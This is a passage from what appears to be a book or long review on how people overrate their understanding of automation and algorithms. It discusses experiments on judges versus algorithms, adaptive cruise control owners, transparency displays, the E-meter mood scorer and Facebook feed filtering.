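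Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box*, found the same pattern in three fields, with about 400 people in each experiment. Some participants read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews or a radiologist examining scans for arthritis. Others read the same description with an algorithm instead of the human. Half of each group rated their understanding of the process immediately, and the other half first tried to explain it.

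| Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

Each person gave only one rating, so rating twice can't explain these differences, but a general loss of confidence could explain part of them. The instructions also told people to write "GAP" wherever they could not explain something, which may have made their ignorance especially hard to overlook. Ratings for algorithms started closer to the bottom of the scale, so they had less room to fall. They still fell, which suggests that people who knew they were dealing with an algorithm also overrated their understanding,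 even though they rated it lower to begin with.

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the pattern to projection, the use of one's own thoughts as a guide to someone else's. People imagine how they would judge a prisoner and assume a judge does much the same. They are less inclined to assume this of software.

To test this, the researchers told half of 400 volunteers that predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend is easy and that ordinary people are good at it. They told the other half that it is difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. After volunteers tried to explain the process, their rating of how well they understood the judge fell by 1.38 points in the group told the task was easy and by 0.48 in the group told it was difficult. For the algorithm, the falls were 0.72 and 0.91, a difference that was not statistically significant. Volunteers' ratings of how well they understood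 their own approach to the task were also more closely correlated with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than for the algorithm (0.48).

In another experiment with 400 people, some participants first described what made them different from a radiologist or from an algorithm. This reduced the later fall for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36 but made no significant difference for the algorithm. Together, the two tests are good evidence that projection contributes to the illusion, but it is not the only cause, because some of the illusion remained when the researchers disrupted projection. Projection isn't always a mistake, since judges are people and a person's own reasoning is at least some evidence of how a judge reasons. People told that a task is easy for everyone might also sensibly conclude that judges do it in an ordinary way.

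Bonezzi and colleagues also ask whether the public holds algorithms to an unfairly high standard of transparency. They mention Eric Loomis, who appealed against a six-year sentence because a company's secret algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. Judges make similar assessments without explaining them and attract less concern. The comparison could support expecting less transparency from algorithms, as they suggest, but it could equally support expecting judges to explain their assessments.

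Cadario and colleagues also tried to make the algorithm feel less opaque. One of their diagrams showed software comparing a photograph of a mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles, then classifying it as low-risk or high-risk. In two experiments, brief explanations of this kind raised the algorithm's average rating from 4.20 to 5.71 and from 4.50 to 5.92. People also became more willing to use it. In an online advertising test for a real skin cancer app, an advertisement that mentioned the mole's shape, size and colour drew clicks 6.36% of the time, compared with 3.29% for one that did not.

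A rise of about one and a half points is large for one small diagram. Someone who has seen the diagram knows roughly what the software does, but not which moles it tends to get wrong or what happens if the photograph is blurred. As with the new display for MD-11 pilots, ratings alone can't show how much of the extra confidence was justified. The same problem applies to charts that explain machine-learning models' predictions to the people who work with those models.

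### A first meeting and daily use

The people in these experiments felt less sure about a process when they knew an algorithm carried it out. Yet some physicians called the humidifier simple, although a microprocessor controlled it by rules they did not know. Opacity may make people humble about their understanding if they notice it, but falsely confident if they don't.

Researchers assigned people at random to read about a human or an algorithm, so the description caused the difference in their ratings of their own understanding. But most participants were volunteers imagining a decision, not patients waiting for a diagnosis. Bonezzi and colleagues also limit their conclusion to people who have no information about how the decision-maker works. An operator does have some information, from past alarms, training and the front panel.

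The evidence about operators is weaker. In one survey, pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the 737-300 were more likely than the others to say they understood all of its automation. In a simulator study, experience made little difference to what pilots knew about aborting a take-off. These results are consistent with daily use raising confidence faster than knowledge, but the two studies involved different groups, and nobody followed the same pilots over time.

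Several differences between the patient and the operator could explain the contrast:

| Difference | Likely effect on felt understanding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The patient knows that the decision-maker is an algorithm | Lowers it | Evidence from randomised experiments by Cadario and colleagues and Bonezzi and colleagues |
| The operator's device looks like an ordinary appliance | Raises it | Inference from physicians' remarks about the humidifier |
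| The operator sees the device every day | Raises it | Evidence for familiar objects, reviewed by Zemla and Corral; inference for automation |
| The device nearly always works | Raises it | Inference from pilots' and physicians' experience |
| The operator can ask a technician or look in the manual | Raises it | Evidence for access to the internet; inference for operators |

In one experiment reviewed by Zemla and Corral, participants who watched a video of a pilot landing an aircraft became more confident that they could land one safely themselves, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". This finding is especially relevant to people who supervise automation, because supervising an autopilot also mostly means watching something else do the job well. The effect may be smaller in a cockpit, since a trained pilot learns far more from watching than a volunteer does.

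Access to help may matter more as more software can answer questions. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake what a search engine or an AI system can easily supply for their own knowledge. An operator with such an assistant might feel well informed about a device until they had to act without the assistant.

To separate the effect of the label from that of daily use, researchers could give two groups the same unfamiliar controller and describe it as an algorithm to only one of them. Everyone would take a prediction test on the first day and again after a month, rating their confidence in each answer as a percentage. If the label lost its effect during the month and confidence rose in both groups while accuracy stayed the same, daily use would be the likely cause of the overconfidence. A third group that took both tests but never used the controller would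 show whether the first test alone had changed people's confidence.

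## Cruise control and other automation that shows its supervisor what it is doing

Researchers at the University of Iowa followed drivers for months after they bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, to see whether their confidence grew faster than their knowledge. None of the earlier studies of pilots had done this. Drivers usually learn such systems by trial and error. They may use one for weeks without trouble, and then have only a few seconds to take over when it reaches a limit.

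### How adaptive cruise control follows a car

Ordinary cruise control holds the speed the driver has set. Adaptive cruise control also measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, often with radar. It holds the set speed when the lane is clear and slows down behind a slower car to keep a gap, which engineers measure in seconds. A gap of 1.5 seconds is 45 metres at 30 metres a second (67 mph) and 22.5 metres at half that speed. When the slower car leaves the lane, the system accelerates back to the set speed.

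Adaptive cruise control can fail even when it works as designed, because designers limit how hard it brakes. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006; in print 2007), the simulated system could brake at no more than 0.28 g, about a third of the car's braking power. At that limit, the car loses about 6 mph every second. A car ahead braking at 0.75 g loses about 16 mph every second, so the gap closes quickly unless the driver steps in.

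The sensor can also miss a vehicle when heavy rain weakens the radar signal, or when the vehicle is a motorcycle or a car near the edge of the lane. The system then treats the lane as empty and speeds up. On a curve, it may detect a truck in the next lane and slow down unnecessarily. Some systems don't respond to stopped vehicles. Seppelt and Lee cite a 1995 experiment by Nilsson in which drivers approaching a stationary queue failed to intervene because they believed the cruise control could deal with it.

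### Six months with a new car

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) gave 37 new owners the same test six times over about six months. The test had 20 true-or-false questions and three traffic scenarios in which owners said how the car would respond. Eight of the 23 items covered what the system does, and 15 covered its limits. Owners also rated their confidence in each true-or-false answer as none, slight, moderate or high.

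| Average | Week 1 | Week 8 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all items | 68.6% | 73.2% | 74.9% |
| Correct, what the system does | 89.5% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| Correct, limits | 57.5% | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 80.2% | 84.1% |

From the start, owners knew what the system did much better than they knew its limits. They learned something about the limits in the first two months and almost nothing after that, while their confidence kept rising. Over the whole period, the rise in confidence was significant (p < 0.001), but the rise in the overall score was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

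The confidence figures and the scores are on different scales, so the final nine-point gap between them doesn't measure overconfidence. Carney and colleagues numbered the confidence ratings from 1 to 4 and divided the average by 4, so an owner with no confidence in any answer would still get 25%. On the original scale, average confidence rose from just below "moderate" to about a third of the way from "moderate" to "high". Part of that rise may have come from seeing the same questions six times.

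Carney and colleagues also sorted the owners into four groups by their final scores and confidence:

| Group | Owners | Final score | Final confidence | Change in score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, confident | 10 | 90.5% | 93.6% | +15.2 | +19.2 |
| Strong, unconfident | 8 | 87.5% | 75.0% | +25.0 | +2.8 |
| Weak, confident | 12 | 67.0% | 89.8% | −3.6 | +18.5 |
| Weak, unconfident | 7 | 51.6% | 71.1% | −11.2 | +8.9 |

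The largest group became much more confident without learning anything measurable. *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023), a report on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), says that earlier studies had also found drivers with little knowledge and high confidence.

The table exaggerates the contrast, however. The groups depend on the final test, so anyone who happened to do badly that day was more likely to land in a weak group and appear to have got worse. The questions were also about a typical system, so an owner whose car handled stopped vehicles better than most could have been confidently right about that car and still lost marks.

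Confidence was somewhat related to knowledge. Averaged across the groups, the 22 confident owners scored about 78% and the 15 unconfident ones about 71%. Hungund, McDonough and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Outcome Measures to Evaluate Drivers' Knowledge of Vehicle Automation*, tested 65 drivers in a simulator and list confidence among the strong predictors of what drivers know about adaptive cruise control. Drivers could still be overconfident, since this correlation doesn't measure how far their confidence exceeds their knowledge.

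A survey about fully autonomous cars found the opposite pattern. According to Streetsblog California's *Study* (2021), 37% of drivers understood what such a car can and can't do, and those who said they knew "a great deal about AVs" were less likely to do well on the test. Few people have used an autonomous car, so their confidence presumably came from advertising and news. Some drivers may even be unsure which systems their own car has. *Do I have it?*, by Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, addresses this question.

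### What experience does and doesn't teach

Drivers seem to learn the limits they encounter. Carney and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and others in which 15 people drove the same route ten times with adaptive cruise control. Their understanding improved steeply in the first session and levelled off after the fifth, at about 115 miles. They were less aware of limits they had not experienced. ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* reports another study, in which drivers who met rare situations that the system could not handle understood it better than those who met only routine ones.

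Drivers can have serious gaps in their understanding of a system even after using it for a long time. In a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, only two early adopters of adaptive cruise control knew that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. The early adopters came to trust the system more with experience, but they did not appear to become more complacent.

The benefit of better knowledge for driving is less clear. At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners in Carney and colleagues' study drove a simulator, where they met a slow motorcycle that the cruise control did not detect, roadworks in their lane, and a car ahead that drifted towards the shoulder until the system no longer detected it. Owners with higher test scores did not react faster. When the researchers added to the analysis drivers from an earlier study, whom they had screened and trained to have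 either a strong or a weak mental model, higher scorers did react faster in all three situations. Differences in knowledge may therefore matter mainly when they are large, though the extra training could also have helped the strong group in ways the test did not measure.

In Zhang, Kim and Brennan's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (2025), 120 drivers took part in two experiments on different kinds of training. Every kind generally improved knowledge, and training with feedback on answers improved it most. But no kind led to significantly better decisions than the others about when to switch the systems off in a simulator. One kind of training can therefore teach drivers more than another without improving their decisions. These results don't show that training is useless for such decisions, because every group had some.

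Drivers can also misjudge their awareness of the road, and could do so even if they knew every limit of the system. Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers "out of the loop" and at risk* reports a simulator study at Macquarie University. When the car drove itself, people rated their situation awareness higher than when they drove, but they were slower to recognise hazards.

### A shape that shows the cruise control's limits

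When the car ahead brakes gradually, the gap may shrink for a while before a driver can see the change. Seppelt and Lee designed a display to make it obvious earlier. A small screen on the dashboard showed one yellow shape, which moved and stretched with three quantities:

| Quantity | Calculation | Effect on the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Distance ÷ own speed | Moves down as the headway shrinks |
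| Time to collision | Distance ÷ closing speed | Grows taller as a collision gets nearer |
| Closing speed | Own speed − speed of the car ahead | Grows wider as the closing speed rises |

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second, 45 metres behind another doing 25. The headway is 1.5 seconds, the closing speed is 5 metres a second, and the cars would collide in nine seconds. If the car ahead brakes to 15 metres a second and the gap shrinks to 30 metres, the headway is one second and the cars would collide in two seconds. The shape on the display would drop, widen and become much taller, similar to the way an approaching object appears to grow.

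While the driver was closing on the car ahead or matching its speed, the shape was a triangle like a US yield sign. When the car ahead pulled away, it changed smoothly into a trapezoid. A dashed line near the bottom marked a headway of about 1.5 seconds, and two sloping lines marked the 0.28 g braking limit. When the shape crossed the sloping lines, the cruise control could not brake hard enough. In rain, the yellow faded towards grey as the radar became less reliable. If the radar lost the car ahead, the shape froze, then jumped to its correct position when the signal returned.

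Twenty-four drivers aged 25 to 40 took part in a simulator test of the display, which only some of them had. Each made four 20-minute drives, two with cruise control available and two without, in heavy traffic or in rain. The researchers told the drivers the cruise control's braking limit and pointed out the shapes and lines, but did not explain what the lines meant. In the traffic drives, the car ahead repeatedly braked too hard for the cruise control. In the rain drives, the radar could fail 44 times in a single drive, for half a second to about five seconds each time.

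In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner and more often. They reacted about equally fast to all failures, while drivers without it took longer to react to the more severe ones. Drivers with the display also braked at a headway close to the 1.5 seconds they had been asked to keep, and they had no collisions, compared with five in the other group.

Seppelt and Lee give p = 0.025 for the difference in collisions, but with so few collisions, an exact calculation gives about 0.06. Both figures would be misleading if one careless driver had several of the collisions. The braking results are stronger because they are based on many more events.

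The display's effect on reliance was subtler. Drivers with and without it used the cruise control about two-thirds of the time when it was working properly. Both groups used it less as its failures grew worse, and were slow to return to it when the failures eased. The researchers also sorted 163 takeovers by drivers into eight types. The display did not significantly change the mix of types or the proportion of safe takeovers. In one type, drivers in traffic took over before the hardest braking began, and drivers with the display made nine of those 11 takeovers (p = 0.035). Because this was one significant result among eight types, it is weak evidence that drivers had learned to anticipate the cruise control's limit.

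The display gave no benefit in the rain. Many drivers had already switched the cruise control off, so they encountered few failures. Seppelt and Lee also think the fading colour hid the frozen shape, which was the real sign of trouble. Like the drop-counting controller in the heart operation, the display depended on a sensor that could stop measuring.

Drivers with the display also kept a more consistent distance when they drove without cruise control. This helps road safety but makes the result harder to interpret. The shape showed where the car ahead was and how fast it was getting closer, and a driver could use that information to brake without understanding what the cruise control was doing. To isolate the effect of showing the automation's limits, researchers would have to compare the display with a version that had the moving shape but no lines.

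### Continuous displays and warnings

Seppelt and Lee argue that people who can watch automation in ordinary conditions learn what its normal behaviour looks like, and so notice when it begins to change. A warning that sounds only when the automation reaches its limit gives them nothing to learn from beforehand and less time to act. Many designers nevertheless prefer to alert people only when automation fails and needs immediate attention, arguing that a display that is always on draws the driver's eyes from the road.

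Their experiment partly answers the worry about distraction. During the drives, volunteers listened to messages comparing restaurants and answered questions about them. In the rain, drivers with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. The difference in traffic was similar but not quite statistically significant. If watching the shape had taken much effort, drivers with the display should have answered more slowly.

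Seppelt and Lee conclude that informing drivers "may be more effective than warning drivers", but they did not test this directly, because the comparison group had neither a display nor a warning. A warning might also have prevented the five collisions. Drivers can hear a sound while looking elsewhere, but they have to glance at the dashboard to benefit from a shape on it. Even with a display in front of them, some pilots took minutes to notice that a symbol had vanished from it.

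The number of failures also matters. Seppelt and Lee suggest that they may have underestimated the display's benefit, because real failures are rare and drivers used to a reliable system are worse at noticing them. But drivers who expect a failure every half-minute have good reason to keep looking at the display, and they might stop after a month without one. A warning would be less affected by this, though it can only report problems that the car's sensors detect. If the radar does not detect a stopped car, a warning that relies on it will not sound. Carmakers can use both methods, so a useful comparison would include a group with the display, a group with warnings, and a group with both.

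### What transparency displays show

Seppelt and Lee's shape is an example of automation transparency, the practice of showing operators what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which tested the idea with licensed crews in a nuclear plant simulator, gives a broader definition: people should be able to observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects directly in the interface. Displays differ in which of these they include. For a cruise control, the main kinds of information might look like this:

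| Kind of information | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Current action | Keeping 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead |
| Reason | Slowing because the car ahead is braking |
| Forecast | Will return to 70 mph when the lane clears |
| Uncertainty | Weak radar signal; may miss a vehicle |

A driver deciding whether to brake needs the forecast and the uncertainty more than the reason, whereas someone learning the automation's rules needs the reason. A display can also show the raw data behind the automation's decision so that the operator can check it.

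Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, lists these options and adds transparency before use, meaning training in how the automation works and when it could fail. He also recommends letting trainees experience a failure, because people learn more robustly from experience than from a description. This fits the findings about drivers who encountered the cruise control's limits. He advises keeping displays simple.

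### Whether transparency helps

Wickens argues that the more a system does for its operator, the more it helps when it works and the worse the operator copes when it fails. Designers can reduce the harm from failures by automating less, but they lose some of the benefit. Transparency might avoid this trade-off. In 12 of the 15 studies that Wickens and colleagues reviewed, it reduced the harm from automation failures, sometimes to nothing, and it increased the harm in none of them.

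That count is impressive and would be unlikely to arise by chance if transparency had no effect. But it weights small and large studies equally and doesn't measure the size of the benefit. It would also be inflated if researchers had been less likely to publish disappointing results.

Rajabiyazdi reaches a more sceptical conclusion in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*: the combined results of ten randomised experiments don't show an average improvement in task performance. The ten came from 46 experiments that met the criteria in a search reported in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023). Many of the 46 did not report their data in a usable form or had tested things too different to compare.

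The two reviews do not directly contradict each other, because Wickens counted studies of what happens when automation fails, while Rajabiyazdi pooled measures of overall task performance. An operator who can follow good advice blindly gains little from an explanation of it, so the benefit may appear only when the advice is bad. Ten varied experiments can also miss a real average benefit. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias.

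Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* and found a general trend in favour of transparency, though results varied by task. The benefit looked most promising where people responded to the automation's proposals, and it came without extra workload. An earlier review from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group found that some transparency seemed to improve performance but that too much could reduce it.

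### Costs in workload and time

Several later experiments used the kind of task that van de Merwe and colleagues found promising. Volunteers managed uncrewed vehicles and accepted or rejected advice from an automated aid. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a more transparent aid led to faster, more accurate decisions and lower perceived workload. Some also received a prompt to slow down and check the display when their trust was inappropriate, but the prompt did not make their decisions more accurate.

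People may use an explanation to save effort rather than to catch mistakes. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) found that transparency made decisions faster but no more accurate, and that people checked the automation less often. Checking less is efficient if the explanation shows when the advice is wrong, but risky if the explanation merely sounds reasonable.

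Reading an explanation also takes time and attention. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Transparency improved their accuracy but did not offset the harm done by the shorter limit. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human* (2025) reports an improvement only among people who scored higher on a measure of attention, so a display can raise average performance even if some operators get no benefit from it.

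The clearest evidence of a drawback comes from the US Army. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 experienced aviators carried out four tasks at once on a computer: responding to lights, tuning a radio, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. Automation could take over a task when a model estimated that the aviator's workload was too high. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching the automation on and off, and let aviators adjust how it made these decisions. In the other sessions, they had only the switches.

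The researchers expected the panel to reduce aviators' workload and improve their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would come next. Instead, the panel increased workload (eta squared = 0.35) and reduced situation awareness (eta squared = 0.29). Eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in scores associated with a factor, and researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large. The panel had no significant effect on trust.

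Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such information by default and providing it on demand. Their panel is a hard test of transparency, though, because it added a graph to a crowded screen, gave aviators another thing to adjust, and showed little that would help with questions such as which lights were on. Seppelt and Lee's shape, by contrast, showed drivers what they needed for the task they were already doing.

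Providing information on demand may not improve accuracy either. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting. Vogl and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed who was in control. Aviators understood the situation much better when the automation suggested taking over a task and left the decision to them than when it took over by itself (an effect of 0.58).

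### Which experiments measured understanding

The first aim of transparency that Rajabiyazdi lists is to support understanding, yet understanding is not among the outcomes in the review. Of the 46 experiments, 38 measured trust, 30 task performance, 24 workload and 12 situation awareness. Some may have included a test of understanding that the review did not count. Situation awareness is the closest of these outcomes to understanding, but operators can know what automation is doing now without being able to predict what it would do in a new case. Trust in automation is also different from confidence in one's own understanding of it.

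Seppelt and Lee measured reliance, braking, headway and performance on the restaurant task. Loft and colleagues measured accuracy, speed, checking and workload. The experiments on time pressure and on trust prompts also measured how well people used the automation, along with workload, trust and usability. These results can't show whether a display gave people a better mental model or just better information when they made a decision.

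The studies of car owners, by contrast, did not compare displays. Carney and colleagues measured owners' knowledge, confidence and reactions. They could also have given half of the owners a screen like Seppelt and Lee's for the six months, and then tested everyone with the screen switched off.

Without such measurements, a display could do harm that people's opinions of it would not reveal. Rajabiyazdi cites a 2019 experiment by Adhikari and colleagues in which people who received more information about a machine-learning system's reasoning performed worse on their task but reported understanding the reasoning better.

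## Showing users how a mood-scoring program and a news feed work

People can usually tell whether a program has scored their mood correctly, though most can't check a medical algorithm's result. Springer and Whittaker (2018) made use of this in *Progressive Disclosure* with the E-meter, a program that scores how positive or negative a piece of personal writing is. Users could judge the score, but they needed a display to see how the program had calculated it. A few years earlier, other researchers had shown Facebook users the posts that the site's news feed left out.

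### A mood meter that moved at random

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about three recent events while an early E-meter supposedly used an algorithm to assess the mood of their writing. Its gauge actually moved slightly up or down at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters, with a gradual drift in one direction. The median rating of its accuracy was 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, or "slightly accurate".

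Many users tested the meter, but their tests did not always expose it. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the meter rise both times, and decided that the program was "obviously thinking family = nice". Another excused a poor result with "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if the meter might have detected feelings they had left out of their text. Like the physician who thought the humidifier counted breaths, these users had based their mental model on a coincidence.

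Springer and colleagues attribute the ratings to confirmation bias, people's tendency to notice evidence for what they already believe. Luck could also explain some of them. A gauge that drifts in a random direction will match a clearly positive or clearly negative text about half the time, and a user who sees a match has some reason to call the gauge accurate. The sample was also tiny, and the researchers changed the program after each of the first four people tried it.

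### How the working version scored a text

For the working E-meter, Springer and Whittaker took 6,249 short diary entries by 164 people who had also rated their own moods. They used linear regression to find the 600 words that best predicted the ratings and to give each word a weight. The program looks up the words in a text and adds their weights:

score = starting value + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Each w is the weight of one listed word, and words not on the list add nothing. The program ignores word order, so "not" can't reverse the meaning of "thrilled". On diary entries set aside for testing, the model explained a quarter of the variation in people's moods. Its average error was about 16 points on the E-meter's scale of 0 to 100.

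Springer and Whittaker built two displays. One showed only the overall score, as a gauge that filled and turned green for positive writing, or emptied and turned red for negative writing. The other had the same gauge but also coloured each listed word, from green for positive words to red for negative ones. Both used the same calculation. They chose a simple model partly because colours could show how it worked, which would have been much harder with a neural network.

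### Users who saw less and credited the program with more

In the main comparison, 74 people recruited online used both displays, half of them in each order. The researchers had excluded another 26 because of their answers to open questions. Before writing anything, participants watched animations of the two displays scoring Latin filler text. They expected the display with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.24 for the display with the overall score (p = 0.022).

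That advantage disappeared after people had written at least 100 words with each display, when 37 preferred the coloured words and 37 the overall score. They trusted the two about equally. Thirteen of those who chose the overall score said the colours were distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the displays.

Of the people who preferred the overall score, 24%, or about nine, said they did so because it took the context of their writing into account. One liked that it "seems to focus on the whole and not each word". In fact, both displays used the same sum of word weights, so the overall score took no account of context. The bare gauge made a simple program look sophisticated, whereas the humidifier's bare front panel had hidden how complicated that device was.

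These people had seen the coloured words too, but did not realise that the other display worked the same way. The mistake was reasonable because the questionnaire called the displays two systems, so someone who saw one rating single words might guess that the other did something different. The 24% comes from reasons that people volunteered, so others may have believed the same without writing it down.

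Hiding the calculation sometimes made the program seem crude. In a separate experiment, where each person saw only one display, a user who saw the overall score thought the program was reacting to typing speed. Another thought it measured the length and speed of the typing. People seem to have imagined a clever method when the score looked right and a crude one when it looked wrong.

### How an overall score hides small errors

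An overall score can be roughly right even if the program misjudges most of the words. Suppose someone writes, "I was not thrilled that my best friend forgot my birthday. I felt isolated and angry." In this invented example, the score starts at 50 and the program has weights for only three of the words:

| Word | Meaning in the text | Weight | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| thrilled | Negative, because of "not" | +6 | Green |
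| friend | Negative, because the friend forgot | +4 | Green |
| isolated | Strongly negative | None | None |
| angry | Strongly negative | −25 | Red |

The score is 50 + 6 + 4 − 25 = 35, which is on the negative side, as the writer would expect. Someone who sees only the gauge sees a correct answer but misses the three mistakes that the colours show.

The real users noticed errors like these. One wrote that the word "isolated" expressed the most negative thought in the text, but the program had marked it as unimportant, and "I couldn't get past that". Another complained that "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green" (Springer and Whittaker, *What Are You Hiding?*, 2018). The program's weights came from 164 other people, who presumably felt more positive about family.

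Colours could also look wrong to users even when they reflected a real pattern. The program gave "I" a slightly negative weight, which is consistent with research linking frequent use of the word to low mood, but several users thought it should have been neutral.

### When colours lowered or raised users' opinions

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, report the experiment in which each person saw only one display. Forty-one people rated how positive their writing was, how positive the E-meter had judged it to be, and how accurate the E-meter was. The difference between the first two ratings is the mismatch, m. The researchers fitted this equation, in which c is 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for everyone else:

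rated accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74m − 1.41c + 1.06mc

It gives these predictions on the seven-point scale:

| Mismatch | Overall score only | Coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The colours lowered people's opinion of the program when the score matched their expectations, because the colours mostly showed them its mistakes. When the score was far from what people expected, the colours raised their opinion by showing that the program was at least responding to their words. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.022 for the last term), but the predictions for large mismatches probably depend on few people, since most users thought the E-meter was accurate.

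Interviews with 12 students suggest that the colours also improved understanding. Only half of the students who started with the overall score worked out how the program operated. One suspected that it was responding to tone of voice or that the whole thing was fake. When the researchers showed these students the colours, their confusion mostly cleared up.

The drop in rated accuracy may partly be a correction, though Springer and Whittaker treat it as a drawback of the coloured words. The program was off by 16 points on average, so a user who gave it nearly full marks because of one good score overrated it. The student whose "solid theory" failed had wrongly assumed that the program compared the number of positive words with the number of negative ones. One strongly negative word can outweigh several mildly positive ones. Doubting a wrong theory improves calibration, even if it feels unpleasant.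 Another student began with much the same idea and worked out from the colours that "upset" counted for more than other words.

However, the ratings were about the program's accuracy, and a person can fully understand how an inaccurate program works. To measure understanding, the researchers could have asked users which of two new sentences would score higher and how sure they were.

### Progressive disclosure

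Springer and Whittaker's remedy is progressive disclosure, in which a program starts with a simple display and adds detail when the user asks for it. Early word processors used it to hide advanced controls from beginners. The E-meter would first show only the gauge and a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Pressing it would show a sentence about positive and negative words. A second press would colour the few words that mattered most, and further presses would reveal the remaining words and the source of the data. In *What Are You Hiding?*, Springer and Whittaker add that a program could offer detail when it detects that a user is surprised.

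They proposed this sequence but did not test it. Six of the 12 students interviewed had a button that revealed all the colours at once after they finished writing. One wanted to press it again for a further explanation and said "Damn it" on learning that there wasn't one. That exchange led to the idea of using several steps, but it doesn't show that they would work.

Springer's doctoral dissertation, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (2019), tested part of the reasoning. Fifty-three people each used the E-meter twice. They normally saw only the gauge, but the program interrupted them three times per session to show the coloured words for as long as they liked. People looked about 7% longer for each extra point of mismatch, on a scale of 0 to 3. They looked longest the first time, and most said that this view improved their understanding. Afterwards, 52 of the 53 knew that the program rated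 individual words. But everyone saw the colours, so it is unclear how many would have worked this out without them, and knowing that words have ratings is not enough to predict a score.

Springer also interviewed 17 university advisers as they tried software that predicted whether students would return the following autumn. A "View Detail" link listed the factors that counted for and against each student. Advisers were eager to open it when a prediction surprised them, but the interviewer often had to prompt them to do so when they agreed with the prediction. One adviser expected a student to be at high risk, saw from the list that the student came from abroad, and accepted the low-risk rating. Another agreed with a rating until the list showed a first-term grade average that looked wrong. Showing the factors therefore had mixed effects in software meant for real decisions, as it had with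 the E-meter, though this study had no comparison group.

A later experiment, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, tested progressive disclosure more directly, using explanations of the data behind an AI system. People who received a detailed explanation in steps took in more than people who received a summary, and reported a similar mental load. Showing all the detail at once did not consistently help people criticise the system better than a summary did. People felt most comfortable with summaries, but this preference did not mean they evaluated the system better.

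Progressive disclosure works less well for users who overrate their understanding. The users who thought the E-meter weighed their context were content with it, so they had no reason to press a button for more detail, and a program designed to detect surprise would have detected none. Springer and Whittaker acknowledge that designers need to find and correct such false beliefs. Showing detail early as well as when users are surprised, as the dissertation advises, would reach some of these users.

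The E-meter is outdated. Language models take account of the words around "thrilled", so a user who thinks a mood-scoring program weighs context may now be right. Colouring each word separately would no longer show how such a program reached its score.

### The posts Facebook left out

In 2013, software chose which friends' posts appeared in a user's Facebook news feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked whether a friend's public post would definitely appear in the feed and why the user might miss posts. Twenty-five people (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left out any posts. These users thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

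The researchers then showed each person a display called FeedVis. Its left column contained everything the person's friends had posted over a period of up to a week, and its right column contained only the posts Facebook had put in the feed. Posts in both columns had a blue background, so the hidden ones stood out in white. Another view grouped friends by whether the feed showed almost none, about half or nearly all of their posts.

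Many who had not known about the filtering were astonished by the length of the left column. Eleven discovered that they had been wrong about particular friends, such as by thinking that someone never posted or had closed their account. The paper's title comes from a user who had never seen a certain friend's posts and had concluded that the two weren't close.

Like the 737 MAX pilots who had never heard of MCAS, these users did not know the software existed. But they also believed, wrongly, that the feed showed everything, and they drew conclusions about their friendships from it. Eslami and colleagues did not ask how sure the users were.

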